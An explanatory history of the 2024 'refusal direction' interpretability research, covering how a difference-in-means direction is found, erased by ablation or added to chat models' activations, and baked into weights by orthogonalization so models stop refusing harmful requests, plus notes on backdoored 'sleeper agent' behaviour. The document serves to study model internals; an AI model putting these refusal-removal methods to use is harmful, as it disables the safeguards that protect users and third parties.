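# The refusal direction in chat models, from a 2024 forum post to a NeurIPS paper

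## What does it mean to say that a single direction mediates refusal?

The refusal direction is a line in the space of a chat model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while turning a request into an answer. When a request pushes the activations far along this line, the model tends to decline. Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and colleagues reported the finding in an April 2024 forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, and later in a conference paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They found a separate direction in each of 13 open-source chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, so "single" means one per model.

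The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by analyzing its internal computation, much as a programmer might work back from a compiled program to readable code.

### Refusal and the residual stream

A chat model begins as a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, so it will give a pie recipe but will open its answer with an apology when asked how to make a bomb. In *Refusal mechanisms* (December 2023), Arditi and Obeso compared the scores that one chat model gave to "Sorry" and to "Sure" as the first word of its answer. The difference between the two scores cleanly separated their harmful requests from their harmless ones. So something inside the model already differs between the two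 kinds of request by the end of the prompt, before it starts its answer.

All these models are transformers, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the "residual stream". Every layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Later layers can use what earlier layers added, which stays in the stream unless another layer removes it.

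The vector may have hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. There is no strong reason to expect one particular entry to represent "this request is harmful". Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, rotate every layer's reading and writing to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before, so individual entries have no special status in the residual stream. Weighted combinations of entries are more promising, and a fixed weighted combination is a direction.

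### A concept as a direction

In the classic example, subtracting the word vector for "women" from the one for "men" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) uses this example to explain how a concept, here gender, can be an offset between vectors that differ only in that concept.

Researchers call the general idea the linear representation hypothesis. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states it in a testable form: a given property has a direction, and the further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the property is present in the input. How far an activation lies along a direction is called its projection, and one activation has projections onto a great many directions at once. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), an activation that represents the Matterhorn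 might lie far along both a "tallness" direction and a "peak" direction.

Before the 2024 work on refusal, Marks and Tegmark (2023) described a "truth direction" that separates true statements from false ones across many topics. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) covers this case. The general linear representation hypothesis is not settled. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that it is a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same. The claim about refusal does not depend on most of them. It concerns one behaviour in the tested models, and it holds if one direction in each model is enough to switch that behaviour on and off.

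### Finding, erasing and adding a direction

To find a candidate, the researchers compare averages. They run the model on a set of harmful requests and on a set of harmless ones, record the activations at a given layer and token near the end of the prompt, and average each set. The difference in means is

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

where μ stands for the average activation over a set. Averaging does most of the work here. Any one harmful request differs from any one harmless request in subject, length and wording, and over many requests most of those differences cancel. Whatever differs systematically between the two sets survives. That could be harmfulness, or the model's readiness to refuse, or (if the sets were badly matched) something as dull as tone. This is why the name "refusal direction" does not settle what the direction represents. The April post makes no claim on the point and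 allows that the direction may stand for "harm" or "danger", or for nothing a person would recognise.

Dividing r by its own length gives r̂, a vector of length 1 that keeps the direction and drops the size. Directional ablation uses r̂ to remove from an activation x whatever part of it lies along the refusal direction:

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

The piece r̂ᵀx is the projection, a single number: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. Multiplying r̂ by that number gives the part of x that lies along the direction, and the formula subtracts it. Activation addition is simpler. It adds the difference in means, at full size:

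x′ = x + r

Suppose a model's residual stream held only two numbers, and that the activations averaged (5, 2) on harmful requests and (1, 2) on harmless ones. The difference in means is (5, 2) − (1, 2) = (4, 0). Dividing by its length, 4, gives the unit vector r̂ = (1, 0). The second number, which might represent the topic of the request, averages 2 in both sets, so it cancels.

Suppose a harmful request has the activation (4, 3). Its projection is 1 × 4 + 0 × 3 = 4, so the part along the direction is (4, 0), and erasing that part leaves (0, 3), with the vertical number unchanged. A harmless request at (1, 3) would also become (0, 3), as would any other activation whose vertical number is 3. Later layers therefore get the same input in both cases, and if refusal depended only on the horizontal number, they would have no basis for refusing.

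Adding works the other way. Adding the difference between the means, (4, 0), to an activation at the harmless mean, (1, 2), gives (5, 2), the harmful mean. This holds for any numbers, because the difference is the harmful mean minus the harmless mean.

(One might ask why the researchers don't simply subtract r to switch refusal off. On the harmless average, subtraction gives (−3, 2), well outside the range of ordinary activations, while ablation gives (0, 2), close to the starting point. Arditi remarked in a forum comment that some features seem to be binary, refusal among them, and that for turning such a feature off ablation makes more sense than steering in the negative direction.)

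The April post added the direction slightly differently. It set the projection of every harmless prompt's activation to the average value for harmful prompts, whereas the paper adds the same vector to every activation. In the toy model, the post's method would move a harmless activation at (2, 3) to (5, 3), and the paper's would move it to (6, 3). Both methods give the same result for an activation at the harmless average.

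In real models, the refusal direction has some weight on nearly every entry of the vector, but the formulas stay the same. Adding the direction at one layer is enough, because the added vector persists in the residual stream. The researchers erase the direction at every layer and every token, because any later layer may write it back. Ablation removes only one dimension out of thousands, but this takes away part of any concept whose direction is not at right angles to r̂. Experiments are needed to determine whether that damage matters.

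### Two predictions

The claim that a single direction mediates refusal means that a harmful request raises the model's activation along that direction, and that this increase makes the model refuse. Showing that harmful and harmless requests differ along the direction does little to establish this, since the researchers built the direction from that difference. The activation could differ between the two kinds of request without causing refusal. Testing the claim requires changing the activation along the direction and observing whether the model's refusals change.

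The April post therefore predicts that erasing the feature will stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and that injecting it will make the model refuse harmless ones.

Erasing the direction tests whether it is necessary for refusal. If it is, the model should answer harmful requests once the direction is gone; if it still refuses, it has another way to do so. Adding the direction to a harmless request tests whether it is sufficient. The request gives the model no other reason to refuse, so if it does refuse, the direction was enough to cause the refusal.

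Necessity and sufficiency are separate properties, so erasing a direction and adding it test different things. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show with small invented circuits, in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, that neither property implies the other. (Activation patching means overwriting some of a model's activations with activations from a different run. Nanda also supervised the refusal project.) Their argument also applies to refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever it has signal A *or* signal B. A is sufficient, since adding it to a harmless request produces a refusal. It isn't necessary, because erasing it from a harmful request that sets off both signals leaves B in place, and the model still refuses. Suppose instead that the model needs both A *and* B. A is now necessary, since erasing it ends the refusals, but adding it to a harmless request has no effect because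 B is missing.

Arditi and Obeso had already found an "or" case in their 2023 post. They identified six attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another, whose outputs on harmful requests could make the model refuse harmless ones. In reply to a reader, they said they had also tried the reverse on harmful requests, both by giving the six heads their outputs from harmless requests and by ablating them, and the model still refused strongly. The heads appeared to be sufficient but not necessary, and other pathways evidently led to refusal as well. A direction that passes tests of both sufficiency and necessity is a stronger result.

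"Necessary and sufficient" has a narrower sense here than in logic. The tests can show only that refusals become rare or common, so a few exceptions do not refute the claim. The results also apply only to the kinds of prompts the researchers tried, a limit that Heimersheim and Nanda stress for patching experiments. Adding the direction is sufficient only in combination with the rest of the model, because the later layers still have to turn the added vector into a sentence. Erasing the direction could also reduce refusals by making the model produce gibberish, so a drop in refusals is weak evidence until someone checks that the answers are still coherent.

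Passing the two tests shows that a direction can control refusal, but not that it is the only direction in the model that can.

### Feature and circuit

The April post calls the refusal direction a "feature", as distinct from a "circuit", which the researchers had first looked for. Both words owe much of their present use to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on networks that recognise images. *Zoom In* defines a feature as a function that gives one number for each input, and proposes that features correspond to directions. In the toy model, the feature is the horizontal number, which averages 5 on harmful requests and 1 on harmless ones. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them, so it shows how the network computes one feature from others. In the essay's example, a curve detector, the feature is the response to a curve at a certain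 angle, and the circuit consists mostly of simpler line and curve detectors in earlier layers, with the weights that connect them to the later one.

One can therefore find a feature, and even control it, while knowing little of its circuit. The April post identifies and controls the refusal direction, but its authors write that they do not fully understand how the model computes the direction from harmful text or turns it into the words of a refusal. Claims about circuits also need more kinds of evidence than claims about features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires four results for strong evidence of a circuit: restoring the right internal state brings the behaviour back, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on new examples. Erasing and adding a direction cover the ablation and restoration tests, but a claim about a feature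 does not require a replacement circuit.

### The texts

- **8 December 2023.** Arditi, under his forum name andyrdt, publishes *Refusal mechanisms: initial experiments with Llama-2-7b-chat* on LessWrong, a discussion site with a large AI safety readership. He and Obeso did the work, on a single model, in SPAR, a mentoring program for AI safety research (the 2023 post).
- **27 April 2024.** *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* appears on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. It came out of MATS, another such program, and announces itself as the preview of a paper (the April post).
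- **17 June 2024.** The authors put the first version of *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* on arXiv, a public server for research papers. Revised versions follow on 15 July and 30 October (the paper).
- **December 2024.** The authors present the paper at NeurIPS 2024, one of the main conferences in machine learning.

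## How did a search for a refusal circuit end in a single direction?

Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso first looked for a circuit, to learn which parts of a chat model detect that a request is harmful and how that signal reaches the first words of a refusal. Less than five months after publishing their first results, they and three new colleagues reported a single direction instead, and wrote that the circuit search had given them little insight into refusal.

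### The first project

The work started in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which matched students around the world with advisors who had projects to offer, as Sett explains in *SPAR seeks advisors and students for AI safety projects*. A student group at Berkeley launched the program in spring 2023 with 12 researchers and 38 participants, according to *Supervised Program for Alignment Research* (2023). By that autumn, groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford were running it together.

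Arditi and Obeso's mentor was Nina Panickssery, who then published as Nina Rimsky. She had been a scholar in MATS, another mentoring program, in the summer of 2023, according to the MATS profile *Nina Panickssery*. That summer she built a refusal vector for Llama-2-7b-chat and subtracted it to get answers that the model normally withheld, as she described in *Red teaming language models via activation engineering* (2023). Arditi and Obeso studied the same model, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters in 32 layers.

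For *Refusal mechanisms*, the 2023 post, they wrote 16 harmful requests and 16 harmless ones from a single template, "Tell me how to make a …". The harmful requests named objects such as a bomb, a gun or a virus, and the harmless ones a pie, a sandwich or a teddy bear. Because only the object varied, differences in length or phrasing could not be mistaken for differences in harmfulness. Some objects take up more tokens than others, so Arditi and Obeso padded the prompts on the left to align the last token of every object. They measured refusal as the difference between the scores for "Sorry" and "Sure".

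### Activation patching

The main tool in the search for a refusal circuit was activation patching. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and stores the activations, then runs it on a second prompt and replaces the activation at one place with the stored one. That place might be a whole layer at one token or the output of a single component. The rest of the network then computes from the replaced value. If the output moves toward what the model gave on the first prompt, that place carries some of the information that made the two outputs differ. Repeating this for every layer and token produces a map of where that information is.

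The choice of prompts determines what patching can locate. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates where the model stores the language. The experiment can't detect anything the two prompts share. In Arditi and Obeso's template, the prompts differ in the object and in whatever the model computes from it, including whether it is dangerous.

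The researchers stored activations from harmful requests and patched them into harmless ones, which tests whether an activation is sufficient to cause refusal. They found two strong effects, both of which they had expected. In the early layers, patching the token that names the object in effect swaps "pie" for "bomb", so the model continues as if the user had asked about a bomb. In the late layers, patching the final token of the prompt directly overwrites the output signal.

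A third strong signal, which surprised them, lay in the early-to-middle layers, at the opening bracket of the marker that closes the user's turn. This bracket is the same in every prompt. When Arditi and Obeso patched its activation from a harmful request into a request for a pie recipe, the model refused, but its answer was still about pie. It said its ethical guidelines ruled out instructions for a pie "or any other harmful or illegal item". A token in such a model can draw only on the tokens before it, so the model must have passed information about the object forward to the bracket that follows it. This information evidently included the danger, which could be separated from the object's identity.

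### Six attention heads

Arditi and Obeso then looked for the components that had put this signal at the bracket. Most of it came from attention heads, six of which scored above their threshold. Patching only those six heads, at that one token, had a weaker effect than patching the whole stream, and Arditi and Obeso wrote that the heads recovered the behaviour "(kind of)". The model's reply offered to help with the pie, warned that it could not include a recipe with illegal ingredients, and suggested apple, pumpkin and cherry.

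When they doubled each head's contribution, the answer opened with a flat refusal but went on to give tips for a tasty and nutritious pie. The model also declined to explain how to make a quilt, a poem, a fishing rod or a teddy bear. The fishing rod answer cited the risk that someone might fish without a licence, and the teddy bear answer described the bear as a living being. The evidence that the six heads are sufficient is therefore stronger when their contributions are doubled than at their natural strength. It also consists only of sample answers, with no count of how often the model refused.

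For each of the six heads, Arditi and Obeso then subtracted the average output on harmless requests from the average output on harmful ones. The six resulting vectors were similar, so they averaged them into one vector, which they already called a "refusal direction". Adding it to the residual stream at the bracket made the model refuse a harmless request about a smoothie. Subtracting it on a harmful request made the model start to comply. The researchers used the same difference in means in 2024, but applied it to the whole residual stream instead of the output of six heads.

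### Why did switching the heads off fail?

Disabling the six heads did not stop the model from refusing harmful requests, but subtracting their average signal did. At first it seems odd that subtracting the signal afterwards had more effect than removing it at its source.

One possible reason is that the residual stream is the sum of many components' outputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model refuses whenever the refusal signal in the stream is above 4, and that the six heads write 5 units of it and other components write another 5. Silencing the heads leaves 5 units, so the model still refuses. Subtracting 7 units from the stream leaves 3, regardless of which components wrote the signal, so the model complies. This explanation works only if Arditi and Obeso subtracted more than the six heads wrote, and it remains a guess because the 2023 post gives no amounts.

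Backup heads are another possible explanation. Heimersheim and Nanda describe heads that contribute little to a task until someone disrupts the heads that normally do it, and then take over part of the work. In one study they cite, the backup heads compensated for about 70% of the loss. If something similar happens with refusal, other heads would take over part of the work when six are ablated. We can't tell which explanation is right from a report that the model "still refuses strongly", because the signal might have dropped a good deal without falling far enough to change the answer.

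The method also limited what the search could find. Patching activations from harmful requests into harmless ones picks out any head that is sufficient by itself, so the sweep was good at finding redundant heads but bad at finding heads that work only in combination. In addition, the input to a head in a middle layer already reflects how earlier layers processed the harmful prompt. Finding that head shows where the signal passes, but the signal may have been computed in earlier layers.

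### A separate harmfulness feature

Arditi and Obeso hypothesized from these results that the model handles a request in three stages. Early layers build a representation of the task, such as making a pie. Somewhat later layers use it to compute a feature for harmfulness. The remaining layers use both to produce the answer, which is a refusal if the harmfulness feature is active.

Arditi and Obeso's best evidence was that the refusals stayed on topic. When they patched or steered the model, it responded to a request for a pie recipe by refusing to discuss pie, so the interventions had changed the middle stage without changing the model's representation of the task. They concluded that the model represents the task and its harmfulness "separately, or orthogonally".

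The experiments support separating the task from something that leads to refusal, but they provide less evidence that this something is harmfulness. Arditi and Obeso named the vector after refusal and the feature after harm, but their data could not distinguish the two, because the harmful requests were also the ones the model tended to refuse. One commenter asked why the model would need six heads unless they stood for six different kinds of harm, a suspicion that a set of 16 dangerous objects could hardly test.

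Arditi and Obeso listed several of these limits themselves. They had studied one prompt format, although preliminary tests with other formats gave similar results, and four heads appeared in all of them. They had also looked only at refusals of requests involving dangerous objects, and other categories of forbidden request might work differently. They planned to trace a finer circuit with faster, more automated patching methods, and to find out how jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse) bypass it.

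Adewuyi, an outsider, later tried the experiments on two of Google's small Gemma 2 models in *a replication of the initial experiments on the 'Refusal Mechanism'* and found 11 heads above the same threshold. Steering with the heads' combined signal did not induce refusal in the 2-billion-parameter model, and it needed a scaling factor of more than 26 in the 9-billion one. A difference vector induced refusal in both models, but neither method suppressed it. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a blogger's learning exercise with a hand-picked set of objects, but it fits the idea that the particular heads matter less than the signal they help to write.

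### From heads to features

Arditi continued in MATS, now with Aaquib Syed, in Neel Nanda's group, with Wes Gurnee as co-supervisor. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, and its winter 2023–24 round had 63 scholars. According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, Nanda's group was unusually selective. He took 30 people into a remote training phase from 20 November to 22 December, during which the 2023 post came out. The phase ended with a two-week research sprint in pairs, and Nanda admitted 10 of the 30 to the main program, mostly based on that sprint. The research phase ran in Berkeley from 8 January to 15 March 2024, and the April post followed six weeks later.

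The researchers were still looking for a circuit. According to their April post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they tried standard methods, including activation patching, path patching and attribution patching. Path patching lets an overwritten activation affect only one chosen later component, which shows whether two components communicate directly or through a third. Attribution patching is a quick approximation of activation patching that makes it practical to scan a large model. The researchers found "the rough outlines of a circuit" but learned little about refusal from it.

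They give a possible reason in a footnote. Other research had begun to suggest that fine-tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a chat model, changes a model's weights little and does not seem to build new circuits. It appears to refine existing circuits, or to "nudge" activations toward regions that bring out the desired behaviour. Since refusal, in their account, develops only during fine-tuning, they thought it made sense in retrospect that circuit-style analysis had made so little progress. If training had mostly shifted activations a little way along some line, there would be no dedicated refusal circuit to find, and it would make more sense to look for the line.

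That explanation came after the fact, and the April post reports no test of it, such as comparing the same components before and after fine-tuning. The 2023 results would have made a circuit hard to read anyway, because with several redundant pathways, a diagram of heads and connections can grow large without any one part being essential. The two explanations are compatible, and the direction works even if both are wrong.

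The researchers then moved up a level, from components to features. They described features as developing through the residual stream. In the first layers the activations represent little more than the individual tokens, the middle layers add more abstract features, and the last layers convert those into the choice of the next word. They hypothesized that very different harmful requests all lead to one intermediate feature, and that once this feature is present the model produces text in a "should refuse" mode. They compared this feature to what interpretability researchers at Anthropic had called high-level action features, which set off a kind of behaviour lasting many tokens.

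Working on the residual stream instead of individual heads also dealt with the obstacle from 2023. Disabling heads to stop refusal requires finding every head that matters, including any that step in as backups. Erasing a direction from everything that components write to the stream requires no knowledge of the circuit. This works only if all the pathways write their signal along that direction; otherwise the model will go on refusing.

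The April post presents this move as a change in the level of analysis. In a comment added under the post long afterwards, Nanda called the direction a "fallback idea". He recalled that the project had set out to understand the circuit, and that Arditi found a way to jailbreak a model with partial results he already had. In this account, chance plays a larger part and the practical demonstration comes first. Nanda also recalled expecting little from the result, because he already took it as standard wisdom that most concepts correspond to single directions. He came to think he had misjudged how much it would matter.

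The fallback left the original question open, and Arditi later returned to it. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* grew out of a two-week sprint in a later MATS training phase, in which he was the teaching assistant. The researchers worked backwards from the refusal direction, using gradients to estimate how small changes to activations in early layers would raise or lower the later activation along that direction. They found interpretable features that influence refusal and match the content of the particular prompt. The direction gave the search for a mechanism a definite endpoint partway through the network, whereas the difference between "Sorry" and "Sure" had provided one only at the very end.

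### Who did what

In the April post's contributions statement, the researchers say the work builds on what Arditi and Obeso did in SPAR under Panickssery. They credit Arditi with discovering and confirming that ablating a single direction bypasses refusal, and with the "weight orthogonalization trick", which achieves the same effect by permanently changing the model's weights. Arditi and Obeso implemented and ran all the experiments in the post. Arditi wrote most of the text and the demonstration code, and Obeso wrote the part that plots harmful and harmless activations. Syed ran early experiments to test whether interventions along a direction had any causal effect. Gurnee and Nanda gave guidance and feedback throughout and edited the post.

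Panickssery is not one of the April post's five authors, but the post thanks her and Daniel Paleka for conversations and review. Both co-authored the paper. Its contributions statement credits Panickssery with first proposing to extract a linear refusal direction, and cites her 2023 post on red teaming.

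## What did the April 2024 post claim, and on what evidence?

In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Arditi, Obeso, Syed, Gurnee and Nanda reported that erasing one direction in each of ten open-source chat models stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and that adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones.

The researchers hypothesized that all refusals pass through one "should refuse" feature. Their diagram, which they described as stylized and meant only for teaching, shows this feature as the one narrow point between the words of the request and the words of the refusal. If the diagram were literally true, erasing the feature would end refusals for every kind of harm. The April experiments tested this far more widely than the 2023 post, which used only 16 dangerous objects.

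### How the researchers chose the direction

In 2023 Arditi and Obeso had written their own prompts. For the April post they took harmful requests from the public collections AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC 2023, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a large public set of everyday instructions. They ran each model on 512 requests of each kind and averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt, though for some models another token after the end of the instruction worked better. They reported that 32 requests of each kind also gave good results.

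The new data covered many more kinds of harm than the 2023 template, but it was less controlled. In the template, a harmful and a harmless request differed only in the object. AdvBench and Alpaca come from different people with different purposes, so their averages could differ in style or subject as well as in harm. One reader who went through AdvBench found entries that did not look harmful, such as advice to be careful on public Wi-Fi. Arditi thought these came from a part of the collection that the project had not used. He agreed that AdvBench was not a great dataset, but said they had used it because it had many harmful instructions, and that cleaner data might improve the method.

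Averaging gives one candidate direction per layer, so Google's 28-layer Gemma 7B has 28. The researchers tested these on a validation set, made up of harmful requests reserved for this purpose, and picked the direction that was most effective at stopping refusals. They did not consider how well each direction could cause refusals.

This selection step guards against some of the problems with the data. If a candidate captured only a difference in style between the collections, erasing it would not stop refusals, and the researchers would have discarded it. A candidate that mixes refusal with style could still be selected. The researchers acknowledge a similar possibility when they write that a better method than the difference in means might produce a cleaner direction.

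From many candidates, the researchers chose the direction that was best at stopping refusals, so its score on the validation set will tend to overstate how well it works, and an unbiased measure requires fresh requests. They did not select for causing refusals, so their choice did not bias the finding that the direction also causes them.

A reader who had reproduced the result on several models had trouble with Meta's Llama 3, where the intervention worked on some prompts and failed on others. Arditi replied that selecting a direction was the most finicky part of the method and the part he liked least. The evidence therefore supports the claim that each tested model has a refusal direction, but a difference in means taken at an arbitrary layer may not find it.

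### Erasing the direction

The researchers tested erasure on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The requests fall into ten categories, including disinformation, fraud, malware, physical harm, privacy and sexual content. Each model answered them once normally and once with the direction erased at every layer and token. Arditi later told a reader that erasing it in a narrow range of layers was enough, and that the team had erased it everywhere to keep the method simple and clean.

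They scored each answer in two ways. The refusal score is 1 if the answer contains a phrase from a list of common refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", and 0 otherwise. The safety score is 1 if Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that reads a request together with its answer, classifies the answer as safe, and 0 if it classifies it as unsafe. They averaged each score over the 100 requests, which gives the share of answers that scored 1.

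Gibberish can fool the refusal score. Arditi gave the example of a model that only repeats the word "turtle": its answers contain no refusal phrase, but Llama Guard 2 would call them safe. He described the safety score as a crude check on coherence for this reason. The two scores together separate four cases:

| Refusal phrase in the answer | Verdict of Llama Guard 2 | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|
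| Yes | Safe | The model refused |
| No | Unsafe | The model complied |
| No | Safe | The model produced gibberish, evaded the request or gave an innocuous answer |
| Yes | Unsafe | The model apologised or added a warning, then complied |

When the researchers erased the refusal direction, refusals fell and answers that Llama Guard 2 classified as unsafe became common. If erasure had merely broken the models, refusals would have fallen but the answers would have stayed safe. These results are only weak evidence of the answers' quality, since Llama Guard 2 can classify an answer as unsafe even if it is wrong or useless.

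The result held for all ten models:

| Model family | Developer | Sizes, in billions of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba | 1.8, 7, 14, 72 |
| Yi | 01.AI | 6, 34 |
| Gemma | Google | 2, 7 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 8, 70 |

The largest model is 40 times the size of the smallest. The range of developers may matter more, because a quirk of one company's training could not explain the same result in models that four companies trained separately. The list does not include Llama-2-7b-chat, the only model in the 2023 post, so the April results do not directly show whether erasing a direction would have worked where switching off six of that model's heads had failed.

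The researchers present the scores as bar charts, and their text gives no percentages. One reader estimated that between 2% and 7% of refusals remained and asked whether another direction might account for them. The researchers tested each model on 100 requests, and a model that still refused 5 of them could easily refuse 2 or 8 of a different 100, so these small differences between models may be due to chance. If the remaining refusals all concerned one kind of harm, that would suggest a separate pathway for that kind, but the text does not break the results down by category.

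The post also does not say whether the researchers checked the 100 test requests for overlap with the requests they used to build and select the direction. Some overlap would make the method look a little better than it is, but it could hardly produce the whole effect, since an average over 512 requests depends very little on any one of them.

### Adding the direction

To induce refusal, the researchers first measured how far harmful requests lie along the direction, on average:

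p = (1/n) Σ aᵢ · r̂

Here aᵢ is the activation for the i-th harmful request, and n is the number of requests. When the model then processed a harmless request with activation a, they changed the activation to

a′ = a − (a · r̂)r̂ + p r̂

The middle term removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction, and the last term puts the harmful average in its place. The researchers did this only at the layer the direction came from, but at every token, including those the model generated.

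A reader asked whether adding the average without the removal would have worked less well. Arditi answered that the results were about the same, because most harmless requests have a projection close to zero, so there is almost nothing to remove.

This fact also helps to explain why erasure works. If harmless requests lie near zero along the direction and harmful ones lie far above it, erasing the direction gives a harmful request roughly the value that a harmless one would have had. Arditi gave this as one reason they had tried erasure, and Nanda wrote that they had found it hard to get past refusals by subtracting the direction. Adding the direction does roughly the opposite of erasing it, since it gives harmless requests a value typical of harmful ones.

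The test measured only the refusal score, on 128 harmless instructions from Alpaca. Gibberish is less of a problem here because a broken model is unlikely to produce stock refusals by accident. Refusals rose sharply. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list five books about machine learning, saying that doing so would be unethical and potentially harmful. When asked why gamification matters in education, it replied that gamification was not appropriate there and could be addictive.

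As in the 2023 experiments, the answers stayed on topic. The gamification answer also shows a weakness of the phrase list. The answer contains no apology or statement that the model is unable to help, so whether it counts as a refusal depends on which phrases are listed. It reads more like a judgment that the subject is harmful than a refusal to discuss it.

The authors called this result unsurprising and said they included it for completeness. They cited 2023 work in which Zou and colleagues added a harmfulness direction to Vicuna 13B, another open chat model, and raised its refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. A reader objected that the new charts showed a far larger increase. Arditi attributed the difference to the strength of the intervention, which acted on all tokens. He added that inducing refusal had always been easy, and recalled that in 2023 patching six heads at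 a single token had been enough.

The claim rests mostly on erasure, which is also the harder test to pass if a model has several pathways to refusal, as the 2023 results had suggested. The authors also plotted the activations along their main axes of variation and took the plots as strong evidence for a single dimension, but such plots show only that the activations for harmful and harmless requests separate.

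### What was already in the post

In the April post, the researchers had already reported two features of the later paper, the permanent change to the weights and the range of models up to 72 billion parameters. The weight change, which they called weight orthogonalization, prevents a model from writing anything along the refusal direction, so the model behaves as if that direction were erased every time it runs.

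The authors edited the post after publication, adding a section on related work the next day and a link to the paper on 18 June. But The Nonlinear Library, a podcast that turns forum posts into audio, narrated a version of *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* without the June link. The summary in that version already includes the weight change and the claim that the finding holds across model families and scales. In the comments, Nanda told a reader that a single direction worked fine for the Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The paper later covered 13 models instead of ten, but did not add a larger one.

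In April, the evidence for the weight change was a mathematical argument that erasing the direction from everything the components write is equivalent to altering the components so that they never write it. The authors therefore gave no separate scores for the altered models. Arditi told a reader that he saw the change as a nice trick for building the ablation into the weights, not a big conceptual leap. The practical difference is larger, since an altered model can be copied and run like any other, with no further intervention. The original text also included the authors' statement that this created no new risk.

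### What the post left out

The post reported no measurements of how the intervention affected the models' other abilities. Its few fluent examples, which the researchers labelled cherry-picked, cannot rule out damage. One reader made this point and warned that it is easy to fool oneself without numbers. Arditi agreed and said the paper would measure how well the altered models predict ordinary internet text and chat text, and how they score on standard tests such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in many subjects. He told another reader that the preliminary results showed little effect.

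The same reader who had asked for numbers then quickly tested an altered version of Llama 3 8B. The altered version predicted a sample of text slightly better than the original, with a perplexity of 9.2 against 9.8 (lower is better). However, the copy of the original was more heavily compressed, and another commenter pointed out that compression hurts this model unusually badly. The test therefore provided almost no evidence about the effect of erasing the direction.

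The post also did not compare its method with other ways of getting past refusals, which mattered given the project's aim. Nanda wrote in the comments that the project was interpretability work, not directly safety work, and was meant to test whether insights about a model's internals were correct by seeing whether they could do something useful on a real task. He tentatively thought it had succeeded, though less than he would have liked.

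One commenter saw no improvement over existing methods and no results that could be compared cleanly with established baselines, so the work did nothing to lower their suspicion that the techniques were fake. Another commenter, Rohin Shah, thought this went too far. He argued that the researchers had picked one of a fairly small number of practically important behaviours and done something interesting with it, which was better evidence than finding an interpretable feature after looking for anything interpretable at all. The first commenter agreed that this made the results slightly better.

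The obvious alternative was fine-tuning on harmful examples, which researchers already knew could cheaply undo a model's safety training. Nanda conceded that the post had not really compared the two methods. He guessed that erasing a direction would work better for people with little memory or computing power, and he counted a new technique that was somewhat worse than fine-tuning as a partial victory. He then asked whether matching other jailbreaks on HarmBench, a standard benchmark for such attacks, would count as success. The commenter answered that beating the best existing methods under the same assumptions would.

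The researchers also do not report a control in which they erase a random direction instead of the refusal direction. Erasing one random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions would probably change very little, so this gap is less serious than the lack of capability tests, but the control would have been easy to run.

The post mentions preliminary investigations of how jailbreaks act on the refusal direction but leaves out the details. Arditi explained in the comments that the authors had wanted to keep the post short and would write them up soon.

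The researchers found the pattern in every model they tested, but they were not certain it would hold as open-source models grew larger and developers changed their fine-tuning methods. Of the limitations they listed, this one bears most on the scope of the claim. They also acknowledged that they did not fully understand how models compute the direction or how it leads to refusal.

They promised that the paper would have more detail and a more rigorous method and evaluation. They hoped to find out how the direction arises, and thought sparse feature circuits might help. This technique breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and traces how the features influence one another. They also wanted to know whether other behaviours trained into a model work the same way, such as a hidden behaviour switched on by a backdoor trigger. They noted recent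 research at Anthropic suggesting that a single dimension controls this "sleeper agent" behaviour too.

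## Was the finding new?

By 28 April 2024, the day after the post appeared, Arditi and his colleagues were defending it against Andy Zou's charge that others had already done the work. Zou was lead author of *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and changing the concepts a model represents by working with directions in its activations. Arditi's group accepted that the post should have cited the paper, but denied that the results were the same.

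### The argument under the post

One of Zou's co-authors, who posts on the forum as Dan H, relayed Zou's message there. In it, Zou wrote that section 6.2 of his paper "shows exactly this". He also pointed to a demonstration in the paper's code repository, in which adding a "harmlessness" direction to a model's activations bypassed its refusals.

Arditi apologised for leaving out a related-work section, which the group had already planned to include in the paper. He said that *Representation Engineering* had inspired them, and that they had read its section 6.2 carefully before writing to check that their own findings were distinct. They had not known about the demonstration. The group added the missing section on 28 April and removed one headed "Citing this work", to make clear that the post was an informal write-up. They still disputed the "serious allegation" of duplication.

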